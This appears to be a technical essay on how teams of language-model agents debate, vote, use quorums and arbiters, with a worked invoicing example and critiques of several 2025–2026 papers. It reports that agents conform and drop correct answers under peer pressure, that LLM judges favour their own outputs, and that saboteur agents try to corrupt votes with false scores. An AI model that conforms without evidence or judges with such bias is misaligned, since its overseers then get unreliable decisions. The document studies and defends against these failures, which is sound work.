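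On difficult questions with right answers, prompts that described every relationship as positive usually made the group less accurate than prompts that didn't mention relationships. In some conditions the agents agreed more often but were right less often when they did. Agreement was least accurate when the prompts said the agents were open to influence. Even stating that every relationship was neutral gave different results from saying nothing. Shen and colleagues recommend leaving such statements out when accuracy is the goal, unless a test on the actual task shows a benefit.

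Batra and colleagues constructed single messages in which they varied how the sender was described. Changing the sender's track record from poor to strong had more effect on all three models than changing the sender from a member of the public to a professor. Even for Gemma, the model most affected by the title, the track record had more than twice the effect. This could help a planner with accurate records, but a false claim of past success would presumably have the same effect.

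There is less evidence on the shape of the network. Shen and colleagues varied it only in the GovSim resource game, and the effects differed from model to model. They changed which relationships the prompts described, not which agents could talk to each other, so the results are of little help in deciding which agents should see whose answers in a debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested that more directly by showing each of ten Qwen agents the answers of two, four or nine others. On the multiple-choice questions, agreement was 81.6% with two answers, 85.4% with four and 90.1% with nine, but accuracy stayed at about 60%. Showing each agent fewer answers also cut the number of tokens by more than half.

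### Keeping early disagreement available

The best-supported remedy is to record independent answers before any discussion. The invoicing team's planner would ask each worker for an answer, a reason and the evidence for it, and store all three where later rounds can't overwrite them. It would then run any available checks. Shu's results suggest doing this even before asking workers to reconsider on their own, because reconsidering can also remove disagreement.

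Agents should usually be able to see their own first answer during the debate. When Ni and Zou hid it, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to the majority rose from 8% to 89%. The share also rose for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma. But Llama agents gave in less often when their first answer was hidden, 71% of the time instead of 90%, so it's worth testing this on the model in question.

Limiting what workers see of each other's answers saves money, but there is little sign that it makes a group more accurate. Hiding only the vote count wouldn't remove the pressure to conform, because workers are influenced mostly by their peers' reasoning. The planner could instead pass on evidence that the other workers can check, such as the sentence about rounding in the owner's requirements. None of these experiments compared sharing evidence with sharing opinions, so this is only a reasonable guess.

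Mixing models is most useful in the first round, when it can make the workers' mistakes less alike. If the planner looks only at votes cast after a debate, most of that benefit may already be gone.

A minority report keeps a dissenting answer attached to the result even after the agent that proposed it has abandoned it. For the tax question, it could read: "Two workers first chose rounding each line. The refund worker chose rounding the total and cited the owner's requirements. It changed its answer in round 1 without new evidence." Whoever receives the result can then open the requirements and settle the question. The report shouldn't block the result, since about nine in ten of the split decisions in Shu's smaller set were right. The planner can save its effort for close votes and dissents that cite something checkable.

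Finally, a debate shouldn't end simply because everyone agrees, since the agreement may come from conformity. Adding more rounds doesn't solve this. In Shu's panel, 93% of the total rise in unanimity came in the first round. In the longer debates of Batra and colleagues, agents produced about eight million tokens between the sixth and eleventh rounds while their answers hardly changed. A better rule is to fix a small number of rounds in advance and stop earlier only if a test or a document has settled the question. If neither has settled it by the last round, the planner should record the question as open and pass it on to someone who can decide.

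The planner can also ask any worker that changes its answer to name the fact or mistake that led to the change. In one of Shu's examples, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because most reviewers considered the code correct. A planner could reject a change like that automatically. But since models often settle on an answer before writing their reasons, the planner should also check any fact the worker gives.

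### When debate helps

Debate is most likely to help when one agent has evidence that the others don't have but can check. If the refund worker quotes the requirements, the other two can open the file and see that they were wrong. On exam questions, copies of one model share the same knowledge and have nothing to look up. This may be one reason debate helps so little there, and why the failure rate in the debates studied by Pitre and colleagues fell so much once agents could consult documents.

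Debate also helps more on some kinds of questions than others. For Qwen, Batra and colleagues report a gain of 15 percentage points over the first vote on questions from academic subjects, with no gain or a loss elsewhere. Some of that gain may come from unreadable first answers that counted as wrong, because the gain on knowledge questions as a whole was only 1.1 points when every answer was readable. With Llama, debate raised accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%.

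Conformity can be useful when most agents start with the right answer, because it leads an agent that made a mistake to correct it. It may also keep a group from revising its answers needlessly. Llama agents became less accurate when they kept revising alone, but the debating groups did not. In both cases, a simple vote on the first answers would bring much the same benefit for less money.

Agreement can also be the goal. In GovSim, where agents have to limit their catch together or lose the fish, groups with positive relationships generally did better than groups with negative ones. The invoicing team also needs to agree on some decisions, such as whether to store prices in cents or dollars. Either will work as long as all three workers do the same.

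## Votes and quorums

After the workers have answered separately, the planner needs a rule for turning their answers into one decision. The simplest is a majority vote. A stricter rule sets a quorum, a minimum number of matching votes, and leaves the question undecided if no answer reaches it. Engineers developed quorums to handle computers that crash or send false messages. Several language models also often make the same mistake, which quorums were not designed to handle.

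### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when exactly three, exactly four or all five agents are right:

0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct 83.7% of the time. With eleven such agents, it is correct 92.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as such a group grows.

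The effect reverses when each agent is right less than half the time. If five agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 31.7% of the time, and adding more agents makes the result worse. Voting can also reduce accuracy when the agents' average is above half. If agents are always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half, their average is 70%, but a majority vote of five is right only 65.9% of the time.

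When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose again that each agent is right 40% of the time, but that no two wrong answers match. At least two of the five agents then give the right answer 66% of the time, and it wins because no wrong answer has more than one vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes this effect but also reports that models often concentrate on a single wrong answer. Extra samples from such a model only add votes for that wrong answer.

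### How often models make the same mistakes

Return to the five agents that are right 70% of the time, but suppose that in 30% of cases they all give one shared answer, which is also right 70% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls to

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 83.7% = 79.6%

Even an enormous team of this kind could not exceed 91%, because in 30% of cases it has only one opinion, repeated many times.

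The correlation between the agents' errors in this example is 0.3. The formula for effective votes that Batra and colleagues applied to three agents works for any number n:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents' votes is 0.3, five agents count as 2.3 independent votes, eight count as 2.6, and no number of agents counts as more than 3.3. These figures come from a formula for the variance of the average vote, so they don't directly give the majority's accuracy, but they show how quickly extra agents stop helping.

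Measured correlations can be much higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Thirty copies of one model would therefore count as 1.10 independent votes, and thirty different models as 1.65.

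Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies answered before any communication, so they did not influence each other. But if a model tends to overestimate some quantity a hundredfold, its thirty answers scatter around that overestimate, and averaging them removes the scatter but leaves the overestimate.

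The models were small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran with extended reasoning switched off. Making a Fermi estimate also differs from choosing between two ways to round tax.

Choosing models from different companies does not make their votes fully independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their verdicts held about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Weighting some judges more heavily did not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. In the same study, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

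*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in committees of different models had a low enough correlation for majority voting to work in practice. The correlation evidently depends on the task and the models, so a team should measure it on questions with known answers. Suppose two workers are each wrong on 20% of these questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are instead wrong on 12%, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, and five such workers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

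### Making the votes more independent

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving agents different strategies, to make their errors less alike, did not help on competition mathematics. One agent, for example, was told to start with small cases and another to work backwards. Changes to the prompts moved the score by at most about two points, while replacing a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one raised it from 31.0 to 39.3, with eight attempts per problem in both cases.

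Mixing models reduces errors, but a good model can still be better than a mixed team. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams made from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. An ordinary vote also counts all models equally, even though their accuracy can differ greatly. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the weakest answered 57.7% correctly.

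A team can also give agents that are near-copies of each other a single shared vote. If five agents run on versions of one model and two run on models unrelated to it or to each other, a mistake shared by the five wins every ordinary vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images, proposes that each family of models first settle on one vote, so the five agents would have one vote out of three. This makes no difference when every family has the same number of members, and it would be the wrong choice if the large family were much more accurate than the others.

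### Why two quorums must share an honest member

In distributed computing, the members of a group are usually computers that each keep a copy of the same record, such as a list of bank transfers. Quorums prevent different parts of the group from accepting different decisions, which could otherwise happen because messages can arrive late and a faulty member may send conflicting messages to different members.

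Let f be the largest number of Byzantine members that the system has to survive. A standard design has n = 3f + 1 members and requires 2f + 1 matching votes. The smallest possible overlap between two quorums is

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

Since at most f members are Byzantine, any two quorums share at least one honest member. An honest member votes for only one answer in each round, so two quorums can't support different answers.

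Suppose the invoicing team has four workers, A, B, C and D, and two reviewers that collect votes separately. D is Byzantine, so f is 1 and the quorum is three. The first reviewer receives votes from A, B and D for rounding tax on each line. D then tells the second reviewer that it voted for rounding the total, which gives that option two votes, D's and C's. A third would have to come from A or B, and both have voted for the other answer. If A, B and C agree, D can't block a decision by staying silent.

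Three workers would not be enough. With a quorum of two, D could tell one reviewer that it supports A's answer and tell the other that it supports B's, and each reviewer would have a valid decision. With a quorum of three, D could block every decision by not voting.

The argument depends on knowing who cast each vote, since otherwise D could vote in A's name. Digital signatures prevent this and let a reviewer prove to others that it has a quorum. Slow messages can hold up a decision indefinitely but can't create two conflicting ones, so the team also needs a network that eventually delivers messages within a reasonable time. If every message arrives within a known time and nobody can forge a signature, some designs need only an honest majority.

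Honest members also have to keep to their vote, but a language model may change its answer after reading another agent's message and vote again. An ordinary program should therefore record each agent's first vote in a round and refuse a second.

Crashes are easier to tolerate because a member that crashes doesn't send false messages. With 2f + 1 members and a quorum of f + 1, any two quorums share at least one member, which can be trusted to report the earlier decision truthfully.

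| Faults to survive | Members | Quorum | Smallest overlap of two quorums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 crashes | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 Byzantine member | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 Byzantine members | 7 | 5 | 3 |

None of this ensures that the decision is right. Two bank transfers may be acceptable in either order, as long as every copy of the record uses the same order. The number game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* was similar, since any honest agent's starting number was acceptable. But the tax question has a right answer. If A, B, C and D all run on one model and none of them has opened the owner's requirements, they can cast four honest, signed votes for rounding each line, and the quorum then guarantees that both reviewers accept the same mistake.

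### The Six Sigma Agent's error rate

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, that voting can reduce errors to 3.4 per million steps, a well-known target in manufacturing. Their system divides a job into small steps and has five agents carry out each one. A program groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it is big enough. If the vote is too close, the system adds agents, up to thirteen. A language model then picks whichever answer in the winning group seems most correct and complete.

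Patel and colleagues conclude that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faulty ones. This is correct for their system because one trusted program counts all the votes, so no agent can send different votes to different counters, and f + 1 right answers outvote f wrong ones. Their own argument is that a model's errors are crash faults, because models don't try to defeat the vote. But a model that makes an error still casts a wrong vote, which a crashed agent can't do.

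The weakness of these quorum sizes is that they assume errors are independent. If all five agents misread a contract in the same way, f is five, and neither 2f + 1 nor 3f + 1 members would help. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that every agent shares.

The figure of 3.4 is also calculated, not counted from observed errors. According to the paper's appendix, its error rates come from the formula for independent votes. For thirteen agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, that formula gives about 1 error per million, and 3.4 is the target. The system also normally stops at five agents. If it accepts a 4 to 1 vote, as its stated threshold of 60% implies, it will accept a wrong answer that gets four of the first five votes without consulting the other eight agents. Four or more of five independent agents are wrong about 30 times in a million, so the error rate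 could exceed the target if their wrong answers match.

Correlation matters far more. Patel and colleagues give a bound that works like the example in which five agents sometimes share one answer:

team's error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × rate if errors were independent + ρ × one agent's rate

They report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families, much lower than the figures from Fortuna and Bertalanič. Even so, the second term is 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That would be a big improvement on a single agent's 50,000, but it is more than a thousand times the advertised rate. With thirteen agents, the bound guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

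The paper claims that eleven agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because even if the votes were independent, the formula gives eleven agents 5.8 errors per million, above the target of 3.4. Voting on small, checkable steps may still be a good idea, but the paper provides no evidence for an error rate anywhere near the target.

### Scoring answers instead of counting them

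A quorum can also approve a mediocre answer. In some systems, one agent acts as leader and proposes its answer, and the others vote for it if they think it is better than their own. The proposal passes once enough agents support it, even if another agent has a much better one. A bad leader can also waste a whole round, and the next leader may be no better.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe DecentLLMs, a system without a leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel, and separate evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest result.

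It combines the evaluators' sets of scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single score per evaluator, this is the ordinary median. If four honest evaluators give a good answer 80, 85, 90 and 95 and a saboteur gives it 0, the average drops to 70, but the median is 85. Whatever score the saboteur gives, the median stays between 85 and 90.

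DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority quorum. However, the two quorum systems never held a vote. Jo and Park assumed that a two-thirds quorum would accept the answer about a third of the way down the ranking, and that a majority quorum would accept the middle one. With nine workers, those are the fourth- and fifth-best answers. The experiment therefore compares the top answer in a ranking with lower ones, and the top answer should be right more often if the ranking is any good.

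A plain vote among the workers would have been a more useful comparison, and it is easy to hold on multiple-choice questions. The evaluators' results when answering alone would also help. The evaluators included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, while the largest worker had 27 billion parameters, so some of the benefit may come from using better models.

Jo and Park also tested how many dishonest evaluators the system could tolerate. In one example, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of saboteurs that gave a bad answer full marks and every good answer zero. DecentLLMs picked a right answer with six saboteurs but failed with seven, even though honest evaluators were still a majority. Based on the published scores, a plain average would have picked a right answer with up to five. The geometric median added little in this case, probably because the bad answer contained advertisements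 and altered numbers that honest evaluators could easily spot.

### Limiting influence through the network

In DecentLLMs, every evaluator sees every answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* deals with agents that communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It then discards up to F neighbours whose answers scored lower than its own, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it should be able to tolerate. It revises its answer using the remaining neighbours' answers, and the process repeats.

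If agents discard too many messages, the network can split into groups that no longer influence each other. The method therefore requires an (F + 1)-robust network, meaning that of any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Even after each agent has ignored F neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others. The method guarantees less than a Byzantine quorum does, because the agents may still finish with different answers. It also relies on agents to recognise a good answer, and an overconfident agent may discard the right one.

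One test used four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries, on problems from a mathematics competition. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems. With an older method that relies on each agent's stated confidence, the figure was 10.0%, because the adversaries always claimed to be certain.

But the honest agents had started out right on every problem. A simple count of the first answers would have been correct every time, with four right votes out of seven, and would have taken 7 model calls per problem instead of the new method's 91. In this test, the agents would have done better not to talk to each other. The method makes more sense where agents have to communicate anyway, or where no trusted program can collect the first answers.

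### Adding a confidence condition

A quorum can also depend on how confident the agents are. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ends a discussion only if more than two-thirds of the agents agree and those agents account for more than 80% of the group's total confidence. The system measures confidence as the probability that the model assigns to its own answer.

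Suppose five of seven agents agree, each with a confidence of 0.6, and the other two each have a confidence of 0.5. The majority is large enough, but it has only 3.0 / 4.0 = 75% of the total confidence, so the discussion continues. If six agents agree and one dissents, at the same confidence levels, the majority's share is 3.6 / 4.1 = 88%, and the discussion ends.

Seven agents running on a small Qwen model answered 80.60% of mathematics problems correctly with the full method and 78.00% when a plain two-thirds rule decided when to stop. On general exam questions, they scored 78.47% and 77.13%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The condition probably helps by keeping doubtful questions open longer. It does little to protect against a shared misconception, since agents can be confidently wrong together.

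### Voting before or after a debate

If a team both debates and votes, most of the benefit may come from the vote. That is how Fortuna and Bertalanič summarise *Debate or Vote* (2025), which models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. On this view, an agent is on average no more likely to be right after a round of debate than before it. The paper measured the average accuracy of individual agents, here running on Qwen2.5-7B:

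| Type of question | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Formal logic | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Professional medicine | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Choosing the reply people prefer (HH-RLHF) | 46.1% | 45.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed on four of the seven question types, as the theory predicts, but it fell by four to nine points on arithmetic, school mathematics and logic. This may be because these questions require a chain of exact steps, and a plausible message from another agent can introduce an error at any step. These results come from one small model, so the drops may be larger or smaller in other models.

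Newer results also suggest that debate does little to correct shared errors. On the Fermi questions, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the agents' estimates by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. In a second set of experiments, agents that revised their estimates alone improved at least as much as those that debated.

Agents can also vote on each other's answers. In the simple voting procedure of *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each agent receives a numbered list of everyone's final solutions and replies with the number of the one it prefers. This lets an agent abandon its own answer for a better one, which can help when a good solution is easier to recognise than to find. If only the refund worker notices that a function fails for free items, the others may see the problem when they read its solution. But a persuasive wrong answer can win votes from agents that would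 never have produced it. The planner can limit this risk by holding the second vote only if the first answers differ.

### Setting a quorum by what mistakes cost

Raising the quorum reduces wrong decisions but leaves more questions undecided. The table shows this trade-off for the five agents that are each right 70% of the time, first when their errors are independent and then when they share one answer in 30% of cases.

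| Matching votes required | Wrong decision, independent | No decision, independent | Wrong decision, some shared answers | No decision, some shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 44.1% | 11.2% | 30.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83.0% | 9.2% | 58.1% |

If errors are independent, a unanimous vote is almost never wrong, but with shared answers, even unanimity leaves a 9.2% chance of a wrong decision. Nearly all of that risk comes from all five agents making the same mistake, which no quorum can detect.

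The best quorum is the one with the lowest expected cost:

chance of a wrong decision × its cost + chance of no decision × its cost

Suppose that when the vote fails, the planner asks the shop's owner, who always knows the answer but loses $10 worth of time. Ignoring the cost of running the agents, the cheapest choice is then:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Independent errors | Some shared answers |
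|---|---|---|
| Under $33 | 3 of 5 votes | 3 of 5 votes |
| $33 to $62 | 4 of 5 votes | 4 of 5 votes |
| $62 to $137 | 4 of 5 votes | Ask the owner without voting |
| $137 to about $700 | 5 of 5 votes | Ask the owner without voting |
| More | Ask the owner without voting | Ask the owner without voting |

Shared errors therefore greatly narrow the range of decisions for which voting is worthwhile. A cautious planner can respond to higher stakes by requiring more votes if errors are independent, but if they are shared, unanimity is never the best choice in this example, and the planner should soon stop relying on votes as the stakes rise.

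The harm from not reaching a decision varies too. If three workers can't continue until somebody settles the tax rule, waiting a day for the owner may cost far more than $10, and a lower quorum makes sense as long as the team can reverse the decision later. When a decision is hard to reverse, such as sending refunds to a thousand customers, the default should be to do nothing if the team can't decide.

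The planner should also allow for members that fail to vote. If one of five workers often crashes, requiring all five votes will cause delays unrelated to the question. If several reviewers count votes separately and one of the five workers may be Byzantine, the quorum must be four. With three votes, two reviewers could accept different answers, and with five, the Byzantine worker could block every decision.

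The planner can estimate these error rates by running the vote on old questions whose answers the owner has since confirmed. It can then set a different quorum for each kind of decision. A simple majority is enough to choose between cents and dollars, because the workers mainly need to agree. For the tax rule, the planner might require four votes and a supporting sentence from the owner's requirements.

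## Arbiters: who settles a disagreement, and on what evidence

A vote can end without enough support for any answer, and some disagreements shouldn't go to a vote. If two workers need the same function to behave differently, counting the workers on each side won't show which version works. In either case, the team needs an arbiter, an agent, program or person with authority to settle the matter.

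### The steps of arbitration

Suppose the owner of the invoicing program also wants discounts on whole orders, such as $10 off any order of $60 or more. Under the existing contract, `amount_paid` takes one line of an invoice and returns what the customer paid for it. The discount worker proposes changing it to take a whole invoice and return a single total. The refund worker objects because customers often return only one item.

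Workers often carry on without reporting a disagreement, so it is safer to have a program detect it by checking each submission against the recorded contract. Here the program rejects the discount worker's new function and notifies the planner, which acts as arbiter.

The planner then freezes the affected work. Neither worker may change code that uses `amount_paid`, but the currency worker, whose code doesn't use it, can continue. Without the freeze, both workers would keep building on their own versions, and one of them would have more to rewrite later.

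Next, the planner asks each worker separately for the interface it wants, the requirement that interface is based on, and an example that the other proposal would get wrong. The discount worker cites the rule about whole orders, and the refund worker cites the requirement that the shop be able to refund some of the items on an invoice.

Both workers are right about the requirements, so neither proposal is good enough. The planner decides that `amount_paid` will take an invoice and one of its lines, and return that line's share of the payment. It records the decision, the reason and the rejected proposals, updates both contracts and lifts the freeze. Workers can later check the record to see why the function has this form, instead of starting the argument again.

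The planner should reopen the decision if new evidence appears, but not if an agent only repeats its original argument more forcefully. Suppose a customer buys three $20 items, gets $10 off and pays $50. Each item's share is $16.67 after rounding, so returning all three brings a refund of $50.01, and the refund worker's contract forbids refunding more than the customer paid. A failing test with these numbers is a good reason to reopen the part of the decision that concerns rounding.

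### Four kinds of arbiter

| Arbiter | What it can know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program or test | What the code does on the inputs it runs | Passes code that fails on other inputs, or checks for the wrong result |
| Language-model judge | The text it receives, plus general knowledge | Favours familiar or well-presented answers and shares the workers' mistakes |
| Planner with authority | The whole plan and every contract | Relies on its own misreading of the task |
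| Person | What the owner wants, including things nobody wrote down | Is slow and expensive, and may approve cases without reading them |

The best way to settle a dispute depends on what it is about. If two interfaces would both work, the planner can pick one. If the workers disagree about what the code does, running it is better than asking for anyone's opinion. If the requirements don't say whether a refund includes the delivery charge, only the owner can decide.

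Authority by itself doesn't make decisions better. Pitre and colleagues compared teams that differed only in whether they had a hierarchy, and found that those with one switched back and forth between answers less but failed about as often. They recommend that supervisors check the competing answers instead of following the majority.

### What a test can settle

A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. In the panel of seven judges that Shu studied, code counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, and the arbiter ran a fifth of them. One failure therefore proved the code wrong, but code that passed the arbiter's tests could still fail one of the others.

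Shu also let this partial test overrule the whole panel instead of replacing one judge's vote. When applied after the debate, this made the panel slightly less accurate. The published percentages correspond to three overturned decisions, of which one was rightly overturned and two wrongly. In those two, the panel must have correctly rejected code that the partial test passed. A more cautious rule let the test overrule the panel only when the vote was 4 to 3. When applied before the debate, it changed two decisions, both correctly.

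The test in the refund worker's contract has the same limitation, since it doesn't cover discounts on a whole order. It also shows only whether the program refunds $80 for the coat, so somebody has to establish separately that $80 is correct.

### Measured biases of language-model judges

Many disputes are about questions that a test can't fully check, such as whether a design meets the owner's requirements. A language model can read both sides in seconds, but in several experiments its verdict depended on more than the quality of the answers.

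*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all the answers to each question from best to worst without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear to favour itself just because it writes better answers.

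All eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The preference was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem, because the preference was present without names and weakened slightly when the researchers revealed them.

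This measure can't separate a preference for familiar wording from a shared belief. A model that wrongly considers a drug safe may recommend it in the role of a doctor and then approve the recommendation in the role of a judge. A shared belief is more worrying for a team that uses one model as both worker and judge, because the judge would confirm the worker's mistake.

Judges can also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models from 2024 in 9,312 comparisons, with no model judging its own output. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from same-family judges than from other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. Familiar wording is therefore a plausible cause, but the experiment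 didn't establish it.

Not every judge favours its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of the three families it tested. A team should therefore measure this preference in the judge it intends to use.

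The order of the answers had a larger effect in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues. When they showed a judge the same two answers in the opposite order, it picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. A judge that flipped a coin would do so 50% of the time, so chance can't explain the result. These judges tended to pick whichever answer came first. Newer models may be more consistent, but checking takes only one extra query. The planner can ask twice, with the order swapped, and treat contradictory verdicts as no verdict.

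A judge may also reward an answer for how it sounds. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some long medical answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Pitre and colleagues found that debating agents became more confident even when they were wrong, so an arbiter should ignore claims such as "I am 95% sure" unless the worker's past claims of that kind have proved accurate.

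Reading a whole debate doesn't necessarily help a judge notice that something is going wrong. Pitre and colleagues asked a language model to predict, one round ahead, whether a group was about to agree prematurely. It was right in 53% of debates, while a predictor that never gave a warning would have been right in 56%. A small statistical model that used only patterns such as disagreement and changes of answer, not the text of the messages, was right in 66%.

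### When to overturn a majority

A judge that reviews majority decisions improves them only if it is more accurate than the majority on disputed questions. Suppose the majority is right in 75 of 100 disputes, and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever side is correct. The judge corrects 20 of the 25 wrong decisions and overturns 15 of the 75 right ones, for a net gain of five. If the judge shares the majority's misconception in 10 of the 25 wrong cases, it corrects only 12 and still overturns 15 right decisions, so the team would do better without it.

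*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a judge on real debates. Three agents, running on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 1,754 questions alone and then debated for two rounds. The debate ended in a 2 to 1 split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%.

GPT-4o then read the full record of each split and decided which side was right. It overturned 70 wrong majorities and 94 correct ones, which lowered accuracy across all questions by 1.37 percentage points. Always siding with the minority would have lowered it by 19.16 points.

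He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has the same blind spots as the debating agents. That is plausible, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o overturned too many majorities. When it overturned one, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 25.5% for overturning at random, so it could tell good dissents from bad ones to some extent. A judge that intervened only in its clearest cases might have improved the results.

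The paper's system, Minority Sentinel, is more cautious. It takes 22 measurements of each debate, such as how often agents changed their answers and how many times other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. A set of decision trees, trained on debates with known outcomes, uses these to estimate the probability that the minority is right. Minority Sentinel overturns the majority only when this estimate exceeds a threshold. It made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of 1.71 points.

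The gain may be smaller in practice, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they reported results on. With the best single threshold for all questions, the gain was 1.08 points. It also came disproportionately from school mathematics, where all 11 changes were correct. Eight of the measurements come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, but leaving them out reduced the gain only to 1.43 points. As in the experiment by Pitre and colleagues, how the agents behaved was more useful than a model's opinion of what they wrote.

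An arbiter called only when agents disagree never reviews the cases in which they all agree on a wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question in the whole set. Making one of the nine the arbiter wouldn't have helped on these questions. The team also needs a way to question unanimous answers.

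### Combining probabilities and setting a threshold

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents conformal social choice, a method for deciding when to act on the result of a debate and when to ask a person. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer. The system then averages the agents' probabilities for each answer, which is a linear opinion pool with equal weights.

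Suppose the invoicing team's workers give these probabilities for the tax question:

| Worker | Round each line | Round the total | Another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Currency | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Refund | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

A majority vote would choose rounding each line, which is wrong, and the refund worker's doubts would disappear. The average keeps them.

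To decide how much doubt is too much, the system uses old questions with known answers. For each one, it calculates a score:

score = 1 − the average probability given to the right answer

A high score means that the agents gave the right answer little chance. The system sorts the scores of n old questions from lowest to highest and sets its threshold, q, at this position, rounded up:

(n + 1) × (1 − α)

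α is the miss rate the owner will accept. With 99 old questions and an α of 5%, q is the 95th score. For a new question, the system keeps every answer with an average probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.20, so the answers "round each line" and "round the total" both stay on the list.

If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it gives a person the shortlist. If none remain, a person reviews the whole question. In this example, the owner would have to choose between two ways of rounding tax and could look up the right one in the requirements.

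### What the coverage guarantee means

If new questions resemble the old ones, the right answer will be on the list at least 95% of the time. A new question's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th lowest. This holds even if the agents are bad at estimating probabilities, though bad estimates make the list longer.

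The guarantee applies to the list, so fewer than 95% of automatic decisions may be right. Suppose the system decides 60 of 100 questions itself and sends the other 40 to a person. If the five lists that lack the right answer are all among the 60, about 8% of the automatic decisions will be wrong.

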